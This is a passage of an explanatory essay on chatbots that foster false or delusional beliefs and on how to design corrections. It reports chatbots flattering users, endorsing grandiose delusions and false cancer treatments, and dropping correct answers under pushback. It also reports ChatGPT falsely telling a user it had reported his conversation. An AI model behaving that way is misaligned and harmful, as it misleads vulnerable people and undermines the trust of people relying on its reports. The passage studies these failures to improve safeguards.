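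Relatives can help by getting someone away from the chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department. She had not slept for a week and had delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a racing heart, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause. Still, her parents gave her doctors information they might not otherwise have had.

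University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* compares such cases to delusions shared by two people, which often end only when one person is out of the other's reach. That separation is difficult when the other party is an app. A hospital stay may help partly by reducing time with the chatbot, but patients may also get medication and more sleep, and a case report can't easily tell these effects apart.

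Someone with the right knowledge can sometimes test a friend's belief directly. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes how a man called David looked at code a friend had produced with ChatGPT and found that none of it ran correctly. Broken code is good evidence, but it also means that weeks of the friend's work were worthless, so he risks losing face by accepting it. The mental health experts in the article recommend approaching people with careful compassion.

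### When the belief is a delusion

Moore, Anthis and colleagues quote the psychiatric definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the light of conflicting evidence. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, which covers any badly mistaken belief. A person who misreads a bank statement and thinks they are rich is only mistaken if they accept the bank's correction. It may be a delusion if they conclude that the bank is hiding their fortune and nothing can persuade them otherwise. The popular term "AI psychosis" covers both kinds of case and is not a diagnosis, as the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out.

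Specialists disagreed about Brooks's mental state. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan's evidence came from the weeks in question but was only a transcript, while the therapist met Brooks only after he had given up the belief.

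By the narrow definition, his change of mind is evidence against a clinical delusion. He kept looking for evidence, and one clear answer from Gemini had a large effect. But this also makes the case hard to use as a model for treatment. If a good argument changes a belief, the belief was probably not fixed, so successful debunkings will nearly always involve beliefs that don't meet the definition, and they can't show that argument works on those that do.

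The DebunkBot experiments don't fill the gap either. Their participants believed conspiracy theories, which millions of other people often share. Of the 102 reports of delusions that Morrin and colleagues coded, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, which give the believer a special importance. Giving up the idea that NASA faked the Moon landings changes a person's opinion about NASA, but Brooks had to accept that he was not a genius with a duty to protect the world, and he called that moment "totally devastating".

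*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) cites earlier clinical work in which contradicting a delusion often did not work. It also notes that some people's delusions might have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot said, and that nobody has yet ruled this out. If so, a more truthful chatbot would prevent fewer of these cases than the transcripts suggest.

However, treating every case as an illness could also be misleading. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that a purely medical view may hide milder effects on many more people. For example, someone who has spent an evening hearing from a chatbot that their business idea is revolutionary may need only a blunt second opinion.

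For people who are seriously ill, the chatbot can interfere with treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. A chatbot may also change course too late. Nolan recounts the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, who believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. ChatGPT at first seemed to encourage his anger, then urged him to seek help. The same day, his father called the police, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Officers shot Taylor dead when he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

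Some delusions are also hard for a chatbot to debunk because only one person sees the supposed evidence, so nobody has published a rebuttal. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages about his mission. After six weeks of antipsychotic medication, he had improved only slightly and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

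## Designing corrections for beliefs the AI fostered

Brooks gave up his false discovery after describing it to a second chatbot, but he had to think of that himself. A company that wanted to help people like him would have to decide who should deliver a correction, what it should contain and how to respond if the person argues back. No experiment has compared complete designs, so a designer has to rely on research on narrower questions.

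### Choosing who makes the correction

The table compares four possible correctors. "Trust" means trust in the chatbot that made the error.

| Corrector | Reach | Likely change in belief | Effect on trust | Risk of repeating the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same conversation | Immediate, if it notices the error | Large for minor health myths, unknown for firm beliefs | Smallest loss | High |
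| New conversation with the same model | Someone has to start it | Large in one set of experiments | Unknown | High if the model lacks the knowledge, lower if it was flattering the user |
| Another company's chatbot, or a web page | The person has to look for it | Large for minor health myths | Larger loss | Lower |
| Friend or relative | They have to learn of the belief and speak up | Unknown for AI-fostered beliefs | Unknown | Depends on what they know and believe |

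The evidence for the first and third rows comes mainly from Sen and Lee's small experiment. The evidence for the second comes from the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues. In those experiments, the new instance had a full transcript and instructions to rebut it, neither of which an ordinary new chat has.

A new conversation removes the earlier flattery, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 per cent of a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong. If a second chatbot is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong 1 per cent of the time and both right 81 per cent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 82 (about 1.2 per cent). Now suppose the second answer comes from the same model, which repeats 80 per cent of its errors. Both answers will be wrong 8 per cent of the time and both right 88 per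 cent of the time, so when they agree, the chance of error is 8 in 96 (about 8.3 per cent), only slightly lower than the original 10 per cent. Different companies' models probably fall somewhere between these cases, because they learn from much of the same text.

The same chatbot should usually correct itself first, since it is already talking to the person, and then direct them to an independent source. That source should be equally specific about the same claim, because a vague outside criticism seemed to weaken the CBC's retraction. After weeks of conversation, it would be safer to have a new instance assess the claim without seeing the transcript and bring its verdict back to the original chat. This combination is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

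Friends and relatives can notice things that software can't, such as a bottle of tablets that the person has stopped taking. They may know too little to explain the error, but they can bring the person a printed explanation or go with them to an appointment.

### What the message should contain

Evidence against the belief is the best-supported part of a correction. DebunkBot lost about two-thirds of its effect when it had to argue without facts. The evidence should probably address the person's own reasons for the belief, although how much tailoring helps is still uncertain. When a chatbot fostered the belief, some of those reasons will have come from the chatbot. A full correction therefore has to revisit the chatbot's earlier arguments, including any true statements that gave a false impression.

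The evidence moderately supports including a replacement explanation in a correction. Doing so helped readers of the warehouse fire story, though later results were less clear. Correcting an AI-fostered belief may need two explanations, one for the facts that made the belief seem true and one for why the chatbot endorsed it. The second is risky because a model can invent a reason for its own mistake. It is safer for the chatbot to say that language models sometimes state false things confidently than to describe a fault it can't observe.

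The correction should also name the false statement. Such reminders helped readers of news corrections, and a long chat may contain dozens of claims, so the person needs to know which one to discard. There is less evidence for having the AI admit responsibility. Doing so seems to make the speaker look more honest, but no experiment has isolated its effect on belief in a chatbot's claim.

Evidence that people can check outside the chat, for example with a pharmacist or on a hospital website, gives them some protection if the correction itself is wrong. Links may not make a correction much more persuasive, since they added little to the short corrections on Facebook.

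Finally, a well-designed correction avoids humiliating the person who believed the chatbot. They trusted a fluent answer on a subject they may have known little about, and the correction can acknowledge this without praising them for it.

### One false claim, corrected twice

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which one of a chatbot's false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Imagine that a woman with breast cancer hears this from a chatbot and postpones her first chemotherapy session. She found the claim believable because she had read that ginger kills cancer cells in the laboratory, and because her neighbour felt better when she drank ginger tea during treatment. A poor correction might read:

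> Great question, and sorry for any confusion! Ginger has many wonderful benefits, but it may not be the right cancer treatment for everyone. I've updated my information so this won't happen again. Please consult a healthcare professional.

This never mentions what the chatbot said before. "May not be right for everyone" implies that ginger is the right cancer treatment for some people, and "confusion" suggests that the misunderstanding was partly hers. The promise about updated information is probably false. She also still has both of her reasons for believing in ginger. A better correction might read:

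> Earlier I told you that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. That was false, and the mistake was mine. If you have put off treatment because of it, I urge you to call your cancer team today and tell them. You had read that ginger kills cancer cells. It can in a laboratory dish, but so can strong salt water. That doesn't show that eating ginger can destroy a tumour, and no good trial in people has found that it does. Your neighbour may well have felt better because ginger might ease some people's nausea during chemotherapy, although the research is mixed. That would explain how the tea helped her without treating the cancer. I made the false claim confidently, and you had no easy way to tell that it was wrong, so I hope you won't rely on my word this time either. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center has a free online guide to herbs with an entry on ginger, and your team can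 tell you what chemotherapy is likely to do for your type of cancer.

The instruction to call comes near the top in case she stops reading. The message expresses uncertainty only about nausea, where the evidence is uncertain. It doesn't dispute what the neighbour experienced, but gives a different cause. It makes no promise about the chatbot's future answers.

Researchers could test such a message the way *Just the Facts* tested DebunkBot, by removing one element at a time. They should measure whether she goes to her appointment as well as what she believes, because attendance matters most here.

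### Gentle or blunt?

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested how a chatbot's manner affects people who disagree with it. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans discussed a political issue on which they held a strong view, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they knew was an AI. One version of the chatbot argued against them bluntly. Another made its case receptively, by acknowledging their view and hedging its own claims, and ended each message with the kind of question an attentive listener would ask. A control group talked about firefighters.

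The blunt and receptive chatbots both made people's views less extreme than the control conversation did, by almost the same amount (d = 0.28 and 0.27, respectively). The direct comparison between them gave a difference of 0.04, but the margin of error allows for up to about 0.2. That is most of the total effect, so the chatbot's manner could still matter somewhat.

The receptive chatbot had a much larger effect on whether people wanted to talk to it again (d = 1.35). Its users also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them than the blunt chatbot's users did (d = 0.55), and were more willing to talk to such a person (d = 0.29).

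These participants held political opinions, whereas the woman with cancer has a false belief that came from the chatbot, so the results apply only partly to her. The results support courtesy mainly because a correction may take more than one conversation. Hedging is riskier in a factual correction because people may take it as mild support for the claim, as they seemed to with ChatGPT's vaguer fact checks. The chatbot can acknowledge the person's reasons and ask questions while saying plainly that the claim is false.

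### When the person argues back

The woman might reply that her neighbour's doctor recommended ginger, or that the chatbot was right the first time. Even a good correction is useless if the model withdraws it under pressure. UNESCO and University College London tested for this kind of weakness in their report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence.

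Every model gave way at least sometimes when challenged, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, so a model that began at 90 per cent would end between 55 and 59 per cent. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement.

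The report also found that models were less reliable at judging evidence, which matters when a correction has to answer a person's own reasons. The best models answered 88 to 96 per cent of textbook-style climate questions correctly, but only 71 to 77 per cent of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. A chatbot may correctly say that ginger doesn't cure cancer and still misjudge an article someone shows it. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6 per cent in English and 78.3 per cent in Swahili, so the same correction procedure would work less well for some users.

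*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of when models yield to users. It analysed 103,939 replies from eight models, two of which the researchers also ran with maximum reasoning. Whether a model yielded depended mainly on how much work it took to verify the user's claim and whether the model had been specifically trained to resist it. The pressure tactic mattered very little. On difficult puzzles, the two models adopted the user's wrong answer 19.2 and 12.5 per cent of the time without reasoning, and never with maximum reasoning.

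By that account, models should rarely yield on basic climate science, which is easy to verify. The fabricated evidence in the UNESCO test may have been hard to check, but most of the reversals came after simple disagreement. The two studies also used different models and settings, and reasoning could explain part of the gap. A developer can't assume that reasoning will protect a correction about cancer as well as it protected the answers to puzzles.

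Telling a model not to be sycophantic seems to help only a little. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) examined how models responded when users stated a false belief. The instruction raised the share of correct answers from Alibaba's Qwen by at most 7.2 percentage points.

A model that never changed its answers under pushback would also reject corrections from users who had caught a real mistake. It needs to respond to new evidence and ignore displeasure. One safeguard would be to require the model to state what new information justifies changing its answer, and to keep the answer if it can't name any. This is untested, and a sycophantic model might invent a reason, but the user could at least check it.

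### Buttons for checking

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a verification tool makes people more sceptical of a chatbot's mistakes. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information such as the claim about ginger. The assistant was either more or less conversational. Participants saw no verification tool, an icon warning of possible errors, a button they were required to click to check the answer, or one they could choose to click.

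People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation involves a negative version of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. A chatty manner seemed to suppress this belief and make people somewhat less cautious. The friendliness that encourages people to come back after a correction could therefore also make the next error more convincing.

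The warning icon alone did not help, which fits the earlier finding that ChatGPT's standard notice about mistakes had no detectable effect. Credibility fell when people used a button to check. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it, but the people who clicked may already have been more suspicious. The compulsory button avoids that problem because the researchers decided who had to use it.

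The experiment measured how credible people found the false information soon after they read it, so it is stronger evidence for using verification tools on new errors than on old beliefs. A tool's value also depends on the accuracy of its answers. *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023), an early report on ChatGPT, found that people who chose to view its fact checks of headlines were more likely to believe false news.

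Web search has improved such checks, but *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites evidence that Russian disinformation has entered Western AI systems. It also notes that assistants with web search are sensitive to how users phrase a query and to what they already believe. "Why is ginger better than chemotherapy?" is likely to bring up worse sources than "Has ginger treated cancer in trials?" A verification button could write the neutral question, so that the person's belief doesn't influence the search.

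### How much trust a chatbot deserves afterwards

Drew kept people's trust after correcting itself. Sen and Lee treat this as an advantage, and it can be one. Distrust made corrections less effective in several experiments, and someone who gives up on a chatbot may turn to a worse source. But people who still trust a chatbot after an error may also accept its next one. How much they should trust it depends on how likely it is to be wrong again.

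Suppose there are two kinds of health chatbot, careful ones that get 1 per cent of answers wrong and careless ones that get 20 per cent wrong. A user is 90 per cent sure that hers is careful, so she expects about 3 per cent of its answers to be wrong. When she learns that it made a mistake, her odds that it is careful fall from 9 to 0.45 (9 × 0.01/0.20), a probability of 31 per cent, and she should now expect about 14 per cent of its answers to be wrong.

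If the chatbot admits the mistake, she has some reason to trust it more. Suppose a careful chatbot is twice as likely as a careless one to admit an error. The odds that hers is careful then double to 0.9, a probability of 47 per cent, and the expected error rate falls to about 11 per cent. She should still expect far more errors than she did at the start. If careless chatbots apologise just as readily, which is likely when the apology is only a habit of speech, the admission should not restore any of her trust.

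Designers would therefore do better to help people accept the chatbot's correct answers and reject its wrong ones than to try to preserve trust. An experiment could measure this by giving people a mixture of correct and wrong answers after the chatbot corrects itself. If the self-correction makes people accept more of both, the developer has protected the product's reputation but made its users easier to mislead.

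DebunkBot lowered belief even among people with little trust in AI, so the conflict is less severe than it seems. A chatbot can tell people to check its answers about cancer and still persuade them that ginger is not a treatment.

### Telling people about past errors

If the woman never returns to the conversation, a correction inside it won't reach her. The provider may be the only party with both a record of what the chatbot said and a way to contact her. That is a good reason to expect it to notify people of serious errors, much as a manufacturer recalls a faulty car seat.

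The difficulty is finding the errors. Suppose a company runs an automated checker on a million health conversations, 1 per cent of which contain a seriously false claim. If the checker catches 90 per cent of these, it finds 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990,000 conversations, it produces 49,500 false alarms. If the company sent a notice for every flagged conversation, only about 15 per cent of the notices would be right, and in the rest it would be telling people that a correct answer was wrong. Searching old chats for medical errors also intrudes on privacy, and a company that fears lawsuits has a motive not to search them.

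A narrower policy would avoid most of the false alarms. When human experts confirm a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose, the provider could search for that statement alone and contact the people who received it. The notice should contain the elements of a good correction, but the lock-screen alert should not reveal that the phone's owner asked about cancer. The notice should also come in a version that is easy to forward, so that people who had already passed the claim on could send the correction too.

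The evidence for such notices is indirect. The CBC's retraction worked well, but people saw it within the same experiment as the false story. Nobody knows how many people would open a notice about a chat from three months ago, or how much it would change their beliefs. A company could find out by sending the first notices in stages and comparing people who had received one with people still waiting, though it would be wrong to delay an urgent warning for this.

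### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its document describing how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. ChatGPT would have broken that rule when it told Brooks it had reported his conversation.

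In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be truthful, to express no more confidence than they have, and to volunteer information a user would want. It also asks them to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and to take ownership of their mistakes without excessive anxiety. This guidance comes closer to describing a good self-correction, and the constitution's emphasis on protecting people's ability to reason for themselves resembles OpenAI's value of human agency.

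Both sets of principles would favour the better message about ginger over the poor one. But they are too general to settle harder design questions, such as whether a chatbot should send someone to a competitor for a second opinion or how much it should lower a user's trust in itself. They also mostly concern what a model does during a conversation, whereas the company has to find old errors, contact the people affected and decide how quickly to do so. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from the previous October, includes a promise of transparency when the company adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways, but telling the public about such a change is different from telling one person that last month's answer about cancer was false.

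Memory creates another gap. The updated Spec has new guidance on how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what people intend and prefer. If a chatbot persuades someone to treat cancer with ginger and stores this as the user's preference, it could later help them pursue a plan that began with its own mistake. A complete correction would have to fix the stored record as well as the person's belief.

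Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. The Decoder reported in early 2025 that OpenAI wanted its models to be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", yet ChatGPT was praising Brooks's mathematics that May. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the updated Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one, and objects that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about difficult cases.

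Outside standards could fill some of these gaps, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write model specs. They offer some of their own in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. A useful addition would be a worked case in which the model has misled someone for weeks, the person is now defending the false belief, and the model has to decide what to write next.
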